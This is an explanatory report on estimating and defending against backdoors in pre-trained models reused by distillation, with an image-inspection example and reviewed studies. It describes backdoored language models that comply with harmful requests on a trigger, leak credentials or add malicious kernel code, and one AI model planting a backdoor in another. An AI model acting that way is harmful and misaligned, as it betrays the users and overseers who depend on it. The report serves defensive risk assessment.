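# Choosing defences against backdoors and adversarial examples when building on a pre-trained model

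## What is being decided when a team builds on a model it did not train?

A pre-trained model is a neural network that one organisation has trained and others reuse. Training one from scratch takes a lot of data and computation, so many teams start from one they can download. Hugging Face, the largest public repository, hosted more than 1.8 million models when *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied the safety of the files used to share them.

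A team that downloads a model did not watch its training, and it is hard to tell how a large network will behave by inspecting its weights, the numbers set during training. A dishonest supplier, or an intruder who tampered with an honest supplier's data, may have left hidden behaviour in the model that stays dormant until a particular pattern appears in the input. Attackers can also craft inputs that fool even an honestly trained model. The team has to choose which defences to use against each danger and how many resources to give them, without knowing whether the model contains hidden behaviour.

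A manufacturer that photographs every part leaving its production line might want a model that rejects faulty parts and is small enough to run on a computer beside the line. It could find a large image classifier online that already tells sound parts from scratched and cracked ones, and use it to train the small model.

### How a teacher shapes a student

The downloaded classifier is the teacher model, a trained model whose outputs or weights are used to build another. The small model the manufacturer deploys is the student model.

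A team can adapt a pre-trained model's weights directly, which is called fine-tuning or transfer learning. According to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the usual procedure for image networks is to keep the early layers, which respond to edges and simple shapes, and retrain the last few layers on the new task. This often takes only a few hours on a single graphics processor. The deployed model still contains many of the supplier's weights.

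In distillation, by contrast, the student has its own weights, which training adjusts until the student's answers resemble the teacher's. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) divides the distillation of language models by how much of the teacher the user can see. The student may train on the teacher's finished answers, on its scores for every possible output, or on its internal activations. Matching the scores has become the default when suppliers release the teacher's weights.

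The method goes back to Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. A classifier computes one raw score per class, the logit, and a function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If the teacher's logit for class *k* is *v*ₖ, its probability for that class is

$$u_k = \frac{e^{v_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/\tau}}$$

where τ is the temperature. Ordinary use sets τ to 1. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly over the classes, which makes the small values large enough to learn from. *Distilling Word Embeddings* (2015) gives a worked case: a teacher assigns 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 to three classes, and a temperature of 3 softens these to 0.64, 0.22 and 0.14. If the classes were "scratched", "cracked" and "sound", one photograph would teach the student that this scratch resembles a crack more than it resembles a clean surface. A bare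 label carries no such information.

The student computes its own probabilities *s* from its own logits *z* in the same way, and training minimises a weighted sum of two terms:

$$L = w\,H\big(y,\,s^{(1)}\big) + (1-w)\,\tau^2\,H\big(u^{(\tau)},\,s^{(\tau)}\big)$$

Here *H*(*a*, *b*) = −Σ *a*ₖ log *b*ₖ is the cross-entropy, which grows as the probabilities *b* depart from the target *a*, and the superscripts give the temperature. The first term compares the student with the true label *y*, and the second with the softened teacher. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) uses the same kind of combination for image classifiers. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the true labels. The gradients of the teacher term shrink roughly as 1/τ², so the factor τ² keeps the balance between the two terms roughly constant when the temperature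 changes.

At high temperatures, with *K* classes and both sets of logits centred on zero, the gradient of the cross-entropy with the teacher is approximately (*z*ₖ − *v*ₖ)/(*K*τ²) for each student logit, before multiplying by τ². Training therefore pulls each of the student's logits towards the teacher's logit for the same class, whether or not that class is the right answer. The manufacturer could also do without labels by setting *w* to zero and distilling on unlabelled photographs from its own line, but then everything the student learned about the task would come from the teacher.

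Hinton and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network, the teacher, made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller one, the student, made 146 when trained alone and 74 when it also learned to match the teacher's outputs at a temperature of 20. The researchers then removed every image of a 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected a single bias term, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. They tuned that correction on the test set, so the figure is somewhat optimistic. A student can evidently learn behaviour for inputs that its own training data lacks. That is why distillation works so well, and also why controlling the distillation data is not enough to establish that a teacher is safe to use.

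### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone puts into a model during training, or by editing its weights, and that appears only in response to a trigger. The trigger can be an input pattern, a word or a condition. Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary, untampered inputs. An attacker wants both to be high, because a model with poor clean accuracy would not be deployed.

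Gu and colleagues built a small example of a backdoor using the same handwritten digits. Their trigger was a bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in the bottom right corner, where ordinary digit images are always dark. They trained a network on a mixture of normal images and triggered images with false labels, which in one version were always the next digit up. The backdoored network gave the attacker's label on more than 99% of triggered images. Its average error on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for a normally trained network of the same design, so a buyer who compared the two on clean images would have had a slight reason to prefer the backdoored one.

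They repeated the experiment with American traffic signs and a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored detector classified over 90% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. These were small experiments in which the attacker controlled all of the training, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often it happens. For the manufacturer, the equivalent would be a sticker or a dab of paint that makes a cracked part pass as sound.

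### Two other threats that need separate treatment

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker alters at the time of use to make a model err, even if the model was trained honestly. Gu and colleagues call such inputs bugs in non-malicious models. In the taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, a backdoor attack requires some control over both training and the inputs at the time of use. An adversarial example requires control over only the inputs, plus either knowledge of a model or the chance to query it. NIST reports that recent methods can fool a classifier without inside knowledge of it, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries.

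Backdoors and adversarial examples are easy to confuse because both can involve a sticker on a stop sign. A backdoor attacker chooses a convenient sticker in advance and trains the model to respond to it, whereas an attacker using adversarial examples has to search for a pattern that already misleads the model. Starting from a trustworthy pre-trained model therefore addresses the backdoor risk but does not reduce the risk from adversarial examples.

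Malicious code in a model file is an ordinary computer security problem. Many suppliers distribute models in Python's pickle format, and a pickle file is in effect a small program that runs when the user loads it. Researchers have found pickle models on Hugging Face that steal credentials or open a remote connection to the victim's machine. Kellas and colleagues found pickle models in 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025.

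The SafeTensors format protects against malicious code in model files by storing only weight values. Restricted loaders do so by permitting only a short list of operations, though they are less convenient. In a sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, 15.4% held at least one model that the standard restricted loader would refuse. The tool that Kellas and colleagues built loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models and blocked all 84 malicious ones in their test set. The manufacturer should take such precautions whatever else it decides, but they don't stop a backdoor, because it is in the weight values, which a safe file format leaves unchanged.

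### What the team has to work with

Access to the model matters most. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, describes a range from full access to the weights, training process and data (white-box) to an interface that only accepts inputs and returns outputs (black-box). A team with the weights can examine the model's internal activations, prune parts of it or train it further. A team with only an interface can query the model and distil a new one from its answers, but it cannot repair the original or run any scan that reads weights.

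If the team had the supplier's training data, it could search for poisoned examples and retrain without them. Downloaded models often come without that data, so the team can use only defences that work on the finished model. Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed work this way.

Most defences also require a small trusted dataset, which for the manufacturer means photographs its own inspectors took and labelled. Without one, the team cannot measure clean accuracy or tell whether a repair has damaged the model. A dataset large enough for those checks may be far too small to train a good classifier from scratch.

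The last limit is the team's compute budget. Some detectors need a lot of compute before they can scan a suspect model. NIST describes one whose preparation involves training thousands of auxiliary models. Abad and colleagues found that papers rarely report running time, so a team may have to measure it on its own hardware before planning around a method.

The manufacturer is in a fairly typical position. It has the teacher model's weights, a small trusted dataset, plenty of unlabelled photographs from the production line and a limited budget, but none of the supplier's training data.

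### The options

Six courses are open to it, and it can combine several of them.

- Accept the risk: distil from the downloaded teacher as planned and bear whatever loss follows.
- Scan: test the teacher for signs of a backdoor before using it, and decide in advance what to do if the test raises an alarm.
- Replace the teacher: distil from a different model whose origin gives better grounds for trust.
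- Train afresh: train new weights from a random start on data the team trusts, without any teacher.
- Repair: change the weights of the suspect model, by further training or pruning, in order to remove a backdoor that may be there.
- Combine several models: run models from separate sources side by side, so that a backdoor in one of them cannot decide the outcome alone.

### What the manufacturer must estimate

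The prior, *p*, is the estimated probability, before any scan, that the teacher contains a backdoor. It depends on who trained the model, what data they used, and who has handled the file since.

The survival probability, *t*, is the probability that a backdoor in the teacher still works in the deployed model after the manufacturer has applied a given option. Each option has its own *t*, including accepting the risk, since a backdoor may not survive distillation. An attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, so the manufacturer has to set a threshold for "still works". A trigger that makes the model pass one cracked part in ten could already be worth using. *t* also depends on the attacker. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it, will generally achieve a higher *t* than one who planted a backdoor without considering what the buyer would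 do.

A surviving backdoor does harm only if someone uses it, so the team needs to estimate the chance of use separately. Somebody has to know the trigger and get it in front of the camera. A subcontractor who is paid per accepted part has the motive and the opportunity, but a stranger who tampered with a public model to target someone else may never learn that the factory exists. If the backdoor is used, the loss comes from accepting bad parts, which can lead to returned goods, a recall and perhaps an injury.

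The manufacturer has to weigh these against the cost of each option. Computation, staff time and delay are the visible costs. Many defences also reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, and the clean-model cost is the accuracy that a defence takes from a model that never had a backdoor. On a production line, lower accuracy means scrapping sound parts and shipping faulty ones every day, whereas a backdoor causes a loss only if the teacher carried one, the backdoor survived and somebody used it. A defence against an unlikely attack can therefore cost more than the attack itself would, and the manufacturer has to put a price on each of these quantities to compare them.

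Adversarial examples need separate estimates of how likely someone is to attempt them and how often they would succeed against the student. These estimates don't depend on *p* or *t*, because the student can be vulnerable to adversarial examples even if its teacher has no backdoor.

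## How likely is it that the teacher carries a backdoor?

An estimate of the prior *p* would normally start from a base rate, which here is the share of public models whose weights contain a backdoor. Nobody knows that share. Researchers have counted malicious files on model hubs, the public repositories from which people download models, but those files attack the computer that opens them, whereas a backdoor sits in weights that load normally. The manufacturer therefore has to estimate *p* from what it can find out about the particular model, using the file counts and the published attacks as rough guides.

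### What the counts of malicious models measure

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, ran a detector for malicious code on a mirrored copy of Hugging Face for more than three months. They found 91 malicious models among over 705,000, about one in 7,700.

Other counts are very different. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a study by the security firm JFrog that found malicious code in 400 of over a million models, roughly one in 2,500. According to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*, the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face by April 2025 and found "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. That is more than 1% of the versions scanned, about ninety times the rate that Zhao and colleagues found.

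Much of the gap probably comes from what each count includes. A scanner that flags every risky operation will flag many harmless models that use the same operations to load. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 9,544 pickle files. Hugging Face's scan had labelled 21 of them "unsafe", and they counted all 21 as false alarms when they compared scanners. PickleScan, the tool behind Hugging Face's labels, wrongly flagged a quarter of the 706 benign models in that comparison.

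Even a file that runs hidden code may not be an attack. *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (l33tdawg, 2024) relays JFrog's early 2024 report of about 100 such uploads, most of which appeared to be harmless proofs of concept from researchers or curious users.

None of these tools checks weights for hidden behaviour, and doing so across a whole hub would be much harder. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of clean models would raise about 18,000 false alarms on a hub with 1.8 million models. If backdoored weights were as common as the malicious files that Zhao and colleagues found, only about 230 of the 1.8 million models would be backdoored. Investigators would also have no code to read when checking each alarm.

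Finding nothing in a large sample would also prove less than one might hope. If testers examined *n* models with a detector that catches a share *d* of backdoors and found none, the highest rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence would satisfy

$$(1-pd)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{nd}.$$

Testers using a detector that catches 80% of backdoors would have to check 37,500 models and find none to show that fewer than one model in 10,000 carries a backdoor.

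The file rate could overestimate or underestimate *p*. It could be too high because malicious code takes effect as soon as somebody loads the file, while a backdoor in the weights takes effect only when the trigger reaches a deployed model, so fewer people would probably plant one. It could be too low because hubs scan for malicious code and can remove what they find, while backdoored weights could stay online for years. The counts do establish that some people upload malicious models and that confirmed cases are a very small share of uploads.

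### What an attack costs

Anyone who controls a model's training can plant a backdoor cheaply. In 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, altered an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). Digital Trends reported that ten poisoned training examples were enough to make the model reliably write code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The process took about an hour and cost under $100.

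The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to hide a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the altered model, running inside a coding tool, leaked a project's credentials when it encountered its trigger. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes backdoors in five open-weight models of different designs. The models added a potentially malicious payload every time the researcher asked them to change the Linux kernel, and behaved normally on every other task the researcher tried.

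In the cheapest example, *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026), a language model planned and carried out the changes to another model's weights from a plain-text request. This took 16.5 minutes and cost $1.74 on one consumer graphics card. The target models were small, with roughly one to three billion parameters (individual weights). Their scores on standard tests barely changed, so good test scores are no reason to lower *p*.

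Some attacks need more examples than this. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tried to make a four-billion-parameter model secretly upload the user's credentials, training it 161 times on different mixtures of clean and poisoned conversations. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that threshold, and success became common only with about 1,000 or more.

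This does not contradict Paxton-Fear's ten examples, because the two tests used different behaviours and the press account of her test gives no attack success rate to compare. The difference is small anyway for an attacker who runs the training. Pallakonda and colleagues, for example, had a language model write about 9,000 conversations.

The number of examples matters much more to an outsider, who has to slip them into someone else's training data. Earlier research had assumed that such an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison. Researchers mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

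Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models, across all four sizes, received about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter, so the largest of these saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The other half, which were all of the two smaller sizes, received either half or double that amount per parameter. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though those made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents a model saw, and the amount of clean text made little difference.

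The group found the same pattern when it fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack.

These results make it hard to dismiss data poisoning just because a supplier is large. A bigger training set gives an attacker more places to insert documents, while the number needed stays about the same. Souly and colleagues also cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which many suppliers use for training.

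Several steps still separate this experiment from a backdoored product. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Anthropic notes that more harmful behaviours may not follow the same pattern. Anthropic also thinks the main obstacle for attackers is getting their documents into the training data, rather than writing enough of them. The researchers did not test whether such a backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. All of these experiments used language models, so their results may not apply to the manufacturer's image classifier, though Gu and colleagues had already shown that poisoned images can backdoor a classifier.

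### Why a cheap attack raises *p* without settling it

For each person who could have planted a backdoor, the chance that he or she did so is roughly a product:

$$r = \Pr(\text{wants to}) \times \Pr(\text{tries, given the wish}) \times \Pr(\text{succeeds, given the attempt}).$$

An attack succeeds if a working backdoor ends up in the file the manufacturer downloads. Lower costs mostly affect the middle term, the chance that an uploader who wants to plant a backdoor tries to. Suppose, for illustration, that one uploader in 500 wants to plant a backdoor, that the expense deters nine in ten of them, and that every attempt succeeds. The chance that a random uploader plants a backdoor is then one in 5,000. If the attack became free, that chance would rise tenfold, to one in 500. It could not rise further, because the price does not change how many people want to plant a backdoor.

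Since an attack can cost $1.74, a team should stop relying on expense as a protection and think more about who has a motive and who had access. Malicious pickle files cost almost nothing to make, yet Zhao and colleagues found only 91, so low cost alone has evidently not made them common on the hubs.

Cheap attacks widen the range of people the manufacturer has to worry about. When an attack needed a specialist team, it could reasonably consider only attackers who stood to gain a lot. Now that an attack can cost less than $100, it also has to consider a disgruntled contractor, or a hobbyist who wants to see whether anyone notices.

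### What a signature proves

Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance on open-weight models in October 2026. According to Help Net Security, the guidance covers 30 types of risk in five categories and warns that someone may modify, repackage or redistribute a model before an organisation receives it. The companies advise users to "establish provenance before behavior". Provenance is the record of where a model came from and who has handled it since. They rely mainly on cryptographic signing to establish it, and recommend recording the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk.

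To sign a model file, the publisher first runs it through a hash function such as SHA-256 to get a short string called a digest. Changing even one weight produces a different digest. The publisher then signs the digest with a private key that only the publisher holds. A user who downloads the file recomputes the digest and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. If the check succeeds, the file is exactly the one that the holder of the private key signed.

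A checksum published without a signature gives weaker protection. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, points out that its value depends on how the user knows the checksum is authentic. An intruder who can replace a model on a web page can often replace the checksum next to it. The intruder could also replace a public key on that page, so the manufacturer should obtain the key through a separate channel.

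A signature does not prove that the publisher's training was clean. If the training data contained poisoned images, the publisher would sign the backdoored model in good faith and the signature check would succeed. It would also succeed if a dishonest publisher had planted the backdoor, or if a thief had signed the model with a stolen private key.

Microsoft and NVIDIA argue that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". This is right, but knowing exactly which file one has also doesn't show what it will do when a trigger appears. With a signature, the manufacturer can stop worrying about most of the people who could have altered the file after publication, but it must still decide how far to trust the signer.

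A missing signature is weak evidence of an attack, because many honest publishers don't sign. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found that Hugging Face's protections against several risks were incomplete or little used. A missing signature raises *p* mainly because it leaves open possibilities that a signature would rule out.

### Questions that a team can answer

The manufacturer cannot look up *p*, but it can learn a good deal about the model's history and should start with who trained the original model. An established laboratory has a reputation to lose and staff who might notice tampering, though outsiders can rarely check its data or procedures. Researchers at the security company F5, quoted by Help Net Security, note that most suppliers of open-weight models do not disclose their training data and that nothing guarantees the integrity of the training process. They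 were writing about Chinese models but added that models from other countries also have security limitations.

A developer also needs to know who has changed the model since its release. Many downloads are several steps removed from the original. For example, one person may fine-tune a model, another may merge it with a second model by combining their weights, and a third may compress the result to run on cheaper hardware. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, argue that such long supply chains make it easier for a single participant to introduce a backdoor. Each change also breaks the original signature, because the digest no longer matches. Whoever made the change can sign the new file, but that signature shows only that the file came from them.

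A familiar name on the download page is not enough to answer either question. Zhao and colleagues describe attackers who use leaked access tokens to upload under a reputable account, or register a name that a respected organisation has abandoned. The manufacturer should check that the account really belongs to the organisation it names, and that links from the organisation's own website still lead to that account.

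How easily someone could have poisoned the training data depends on where it came from. Images that a supplier photographed in its own studio are harder for an attacker to tamper with than images collected from the open web. Fine-tuning data from contractors or public datasets falls in between. If the model's documentation does not mention the data, the manufacturer should assume that outsiders could have contributed to it.

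Finally, the manufacturer should ask who would gain from attacking it in particular. A general image classifier has thousands of potential users, and somebody who tampered with it would have little reason to target the detection of cracks in machine parts. A model that an unknown account advertises for inspecting machined parts has far fewer users, and an attacker could guess who they are. The most worrying case would be a model recommended by a subcontractor whose own parts the manufacturer uses it to inspect.

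Motive affects both whether somebody plants a backdoor and whether somebody uses it, so it is easy to count it twice. *p* should include only its effect on planting, because the chance of use is estimated separately.

### A worked estimate for three teachers

Suppose the manufacturer has found three candidates. The first is a signed release from a known laboratory. The second is an unsigned version of that release, which a member of the public fine-tuned on pictures of damaged parts and uploaded. The third is an unsigned merge of two such fine-tuned versions, which another person made and uploaded.

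A backdoor could have entered each model by several routes. If *r*ᵢ is the chance that route *i* put a working backdoor into the file, and the routes are independent, then

$$p = 1-\prod_i (1-r_i).$$

When the chances are small, this is close to their sum. Every percentage in the table is either a judgement or calculated from judgements.

| Route (all figures are judgements) | Signed laboratory release | Unsigned community fine-tune | Unsigned merge of two fine-tunes |
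|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider poisoned the laboratory's data | 0.02–0.5% | 0.02–0.5% | 0.02–0.5% |
| Insider or intruder at the laboratory planted it | 0.01–0.3% | 0.01–0.3% | 0.01–0.3% |
| Outsider poisoned the fine-tuning data | none | 0.05–1% | 0.1–2% |
| Person who fine-tuned the model planted it | none | 0.1–2% | 0.2–4% |
| Person who merged the models planted it | none | none | 0.2–3% |
| Somebody replaced a file after publication | 0–0.02% | 0.02–0.5% | 0.06–1.5% |
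| **Prior *p*** | **0.03–0.8%** | **0.2–4%** | **0.6–11%** |

The upper figure for poisoned laboratory data is fairly high because a few hundred documents were enough to plant a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The lower figure allows for how hard it is to get harmful data into the right training set and make its effect last through later training. A signature does not change either figure.

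For the person who fine-tuned the model, the lower figure of 0.1% is about eight times the 0.013% rate of malicious files that Zhao and colleagues found, to allow for backdoors that nobody has been able to detect. A reader who thinks this margin is too large can use 0.013% instead, which reduces the lower end of *p* for the fine-tuned model from 0.2% to about 0.11%. The figures are slightly higher for someone who merges models, because merging is an easy way to put one's own weights on a hub under the names of better-known models.

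For the merge, the table counts two fine-tunes and three unsigned files, but the original laboratory only once, because both fine-tunes started from the same release. The 11% estimate also assumes that a backdoor in either fine-tune would still work after merging. Combining the weights might weaken the backdoor, so the estimate is probably too high for one that somebody planted before the merge.

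The table also shows roughly how much a signature lowers the risk. Without one, the laboratory's release would have the same risk of replacement as the other unsigned files, and the top of its range would rise from 0.8% to 1.3%. If the person who made the community fine-tune signed it, the top of its range would fall only from about 4.2% to 3.8%, because most of the risk comes from the signer and the data. The manufacturer would learn more about this model by finding out who made it and which pictures they trained it on than by obtaining a stranger's signature.

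These ranges assume that nobody was targeting the manufacturer. If a subcontractor had recommended the fine-tune, it would be reasonable to multiply the chance that its maker planted a backdoor by ten, to between 1% and 20%. The factor of ten is also a judgement, and the resulting chance would outweigh everything else in the column. The manufacturer might then do better to look for a different teacher than to refine the estimate.

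If a later calculation needs a single value, the geometric mean of the two ends suits a range this wide, because an ordinary average would be close to the upper end. It gives about 0.16% for the signed release, 0.9% for the fine-tune and 2.5% for the merge. The manufacturer should also keep the full ranges. A scan can move *p* up or down, and the manufacturer may find that its options rank in the same order across most of a range, in which case a more exact figure would not change its choice.

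The estimate should also include a date. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend watching the repositories that distribute a model for changes and newly reported vulnerabilities. If the laboratory disclosed a break-in, or the account behind the fine-tune changed hands before the manufacturer downloaded the file, the figures for those routes would need to go up even though the file had not changed.

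## Will the student inherit the teacher's backdoor, and can distillation keep it out?

If the teacher carries a backdoor, the manufacturer next needs to estimate *t*, the probability that the backdoor survives. In published results on distillation, transfer ranges from almost none to almost complete. Most of that variation comes from what data the team distils on, how much of the teacher's output it copies, and whether the attacker planned for distillation.

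### Why a backdoor can fail to pass

A student learns about its teacher only through the teacher's outputs on the distillation data. Suppose the backdoored teacher *T* had a clean twin *T*₀, and both gave the same probabilities for every photograph in the distillation set *D*. Students that started from the same weights and saw the photographs in the same order would then turn out identical:

$$T(x)=T_0(x)\ \text{ for every } x\in D \quad\Rightarrow\quad S_T=S_{T_0}.$$

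The backdoor could not have passed to the student, assuming the student does not start from the teacher's weights. If the student also copies the teacher's internal activations, those must be equal as well.

Real teachers satisfy this condition only approximately. A student can inherit a backdoor if the distillation data contain something that resembles the trigger, or if planting the backdoor changed the teacher's answers to ordinary inputs. The teacher's probabilities can carry traces of a backdoor just as they can carry information about a class missing from the data. Hinton and colleagues' student learned to recognise 3s from a training set without any, because the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits showed how much each one resembled a 3.

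De Muri and colleagues tested six backdoored versions of Meta's Llama 2 language model. Each backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared. The researchers distilled each backdoored teacher into a clean Llama 2 student by training the student to match the teacher's output probabilities on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. They then tested teachers and students on 300 harmful requests. They also measured the false trigger rate, or how often a model shows the attacker's behaviour without the trigger.

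| Backdoor | Teacher: attack success | Teacher: false triggers | Student: attack success | Student: false triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (one rare word) | 23.3% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| MTBA (any one of several words) | 10.3% | 5.0% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| CTBA (several words together) | 36.7% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| Sleeper (a phrase giving the year) | 21.0% | 4.7% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| VPI (mention of a chosen topic) | 19.3% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
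| RLHF poisoning (a word at the end) | 93.3% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

No student complied with more than 5.7% of the triggered requests. The trigger did not raise the compliance rate for three of the six students, and it added at most three percentage points for the others. The trigger words were missing from Alpaca's instructions or appeared in only about 1% of them, so the students had almost no examples of the trigger to learn from.

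Five of these teachers had weak backdoors, so their students' low rates are weaker evidence that distillation keeps a backdoor out. The sixth is better evidence, because attack success fell from 93.3% in the teacher to 2.0% in its student. But that teacher would have been a poor choice for a real attacker, because it complied with one in eight harmful requests without any trigger, and a buyer would probably have noticed.

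### What changes when the attacker expects distillation

The attackers behind those six backdoors had not planned for distillation. De Muri and colleagues then considered an attacker who could guess which data the buyer would use, which is realistic when many teams distil on the same few public datasets. Transfer to the student depended on how often parts of the trigger occurred in the distillation data, even though the complete trigger hardly ever did. The teacher's answers looked normal, but its output probabilities shifted slightly towards the attacker's behaviour whenever part of the trigger appeared, and the student learned this shift. When the researchers removed all examples containing parts of the trigger from Alpaca and put them back in stages, transfer increased with the share they restored.

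The main tests used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 teacher and a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 student. Attack success in the student reached about 60%, in one case with an attacker who had anticipated three datasets, including the chat conversations the student was trained on. An attacker who anticipated only the Alpaca dataset succeeded 23.9% of the time when the buyer used Alpaca, but only 7.8% when the buyer used the chat conversations and 8.9% when the buyer used programming tasks. The last two rates are no higher than the rate of about 10% at which students of a clean teacher complied without any trigger.

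The same attack worked on other models. With the Llama 2 pair from the first test, attack success in the student rose to 25.3%, with a false trigger rate of 5.1%. A Qwen student reached 63.3%, but it also complied with 45.3% of harmful requests that had no trigger. Distillation had damaged its refusals in general, so the trigger accounts for only 18 points of its attack success. The backdoor that transferred most cleanly made the model answer in French. A Mistral student of a Llama 2 teacher did so on 68.6% of triggered requests and 3.3% of the others.

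The manufacturer distils on its own photographs, which a stranger cannot download. An attacker could still have similar ones, particularly if he makes the parts. Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, tested a case close to this. They split standard image collections in half, giving one half to the attacker and the other to the buyer. The attacker did not know the student's design or the distillation method, and the buyer distilled only on clean images.

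On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, attack success in the students ranged from 61% to 99.9%. When students were distilled in the ordinary way, by matching the teacher's output probabilities, it was between 93% and 99%, and their clean accuracy was only about half a point lower than that of students with a clean teacher. The same kind of distillation gave 70% to 81% on 50 classes from ImageNet, a larger collection. According to Wang and Zhao, their method of planting the backdoor slightly altered the teacher's answers to ordinary images, so clean images were enough to pass the backdoor to the student. Distilling on clean data therefore does not guarantee protection against an attacker who has prepared for it.

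Wang and Zhao also tested their trigger on models without a backdoor, where it moved fewer than 6% of images to the attacker's class. When they ran the same test on an earlier attack against distillation, its trigger moved 85% to 97% of CIFAR-10 images to the attacker's class in clean models. That trigger was in effect an adversarial example, and would have worked just as well on the student of a clean teacher. A published transfer rate is therefore evidence about *t* only if the researchers also tested the trigger on a student of a clean teacher.

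### Copying answers or copying probabilities

Suppose a backdoor has raised the teacher's probability of "sound" for an ordinary cracked part from 0.001 to 0.003. The teacher's answer is still "cracked", so a student that trains on answers alone gets the same label as before. But the change shifts the teacher's logits by about 1.1. Distillation at a high temperature moves the student's logits towards the teacher's, so a student that matches probabilities would learn much of that shift.

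Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, measured how much this matters. They trained two teachers, a Qwen and a Gemma language model, to refuse any request containing a trigger, and the teachers did so at least 98.5% of the time. They distilled each teacher into a student of the same size and a smaller one. Some students trained on text that the teacher had written, while others learned to match its output probabilities. The training material was either 3,000 ordinary questions or 3,000 number sequences that the teacher had generated.

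The table gives the average refusal rate on triggered requests, over four triggers and four students. Before distillation it was 2.2%.

| Distillation material | Student trained on sampled answers | Student matched output probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Number sequences | 2.1% | 9.9% |
| Ordinary questions | 1.3% | 31.0% |

Students trained on the teacher's sampled answers refused at most 5.5% of triggered requests. Students trained to match its probabilities refused up to 85.5%, with the highest rate occurring when the trigger was made of common words chosen using the approach of De Muri and colleagues. Smaller students inherited less of the backdoor. With that trigger and ordinary questions, the larger Gemma student refused 85.5% and the smaller one 56.5%, while the larger Qwen student refused 69.0% and the smaller one 19.0%.

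Rare triggers also passed to the students, at rates of up to 46%, although they had failed to in the Llama 2 tests. Those earlier students were trained to match output probabilities, not on sampled text as Mansurov and colleagues describe, so sampled text does not explain the difference. Stronger backdoors in the newer teachers may be part of the reason, and refusing everything is probably also easier to learn than complying with harmful requests. Most settings had only one training run, so the individual percentages are less reliable than the gap between the two columns.

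A team that searches its student's answers only for the teacher's exact backdoor output can miss an inherited backdoor. The teachers had learned one fixed refusal sentence. When Mansurov and colleagues searched the students' answers for that sentence, they found an attack success rate of 0.0% in every case, even for the student that refused 85.5% of the time, because the students had learned to refuse in different words. The higher figures come from a language model that judged each answer, and its judgements matched human labels on 98% of a sample of 50.

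Sampled answers can still pass on some of what a teacher has learned. Teachers trained on test questions from two standard benchmarks, or on related practice questions, passed on some of that advantage even through number sequences. The smaller Qwen student's score on one benchmark rose from 50.0% to 56.3%, while number sequences from a clean teacher lowered it to 47.4%. Knowledge of a subject affects almost all of a model's output, whereas a backdoor is meant to affect it only when the trigger is present. A backdoor that also changed ordinary answers might therefore pass to the student.

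The manufacturer could apply the idea by keeping only the teacher's top class for each photograph, but the discarded probabilities contain the information about similar classes that makes distillation work so well. The evidence for the protection comes from language models, so an image classifier may not benefit as much.

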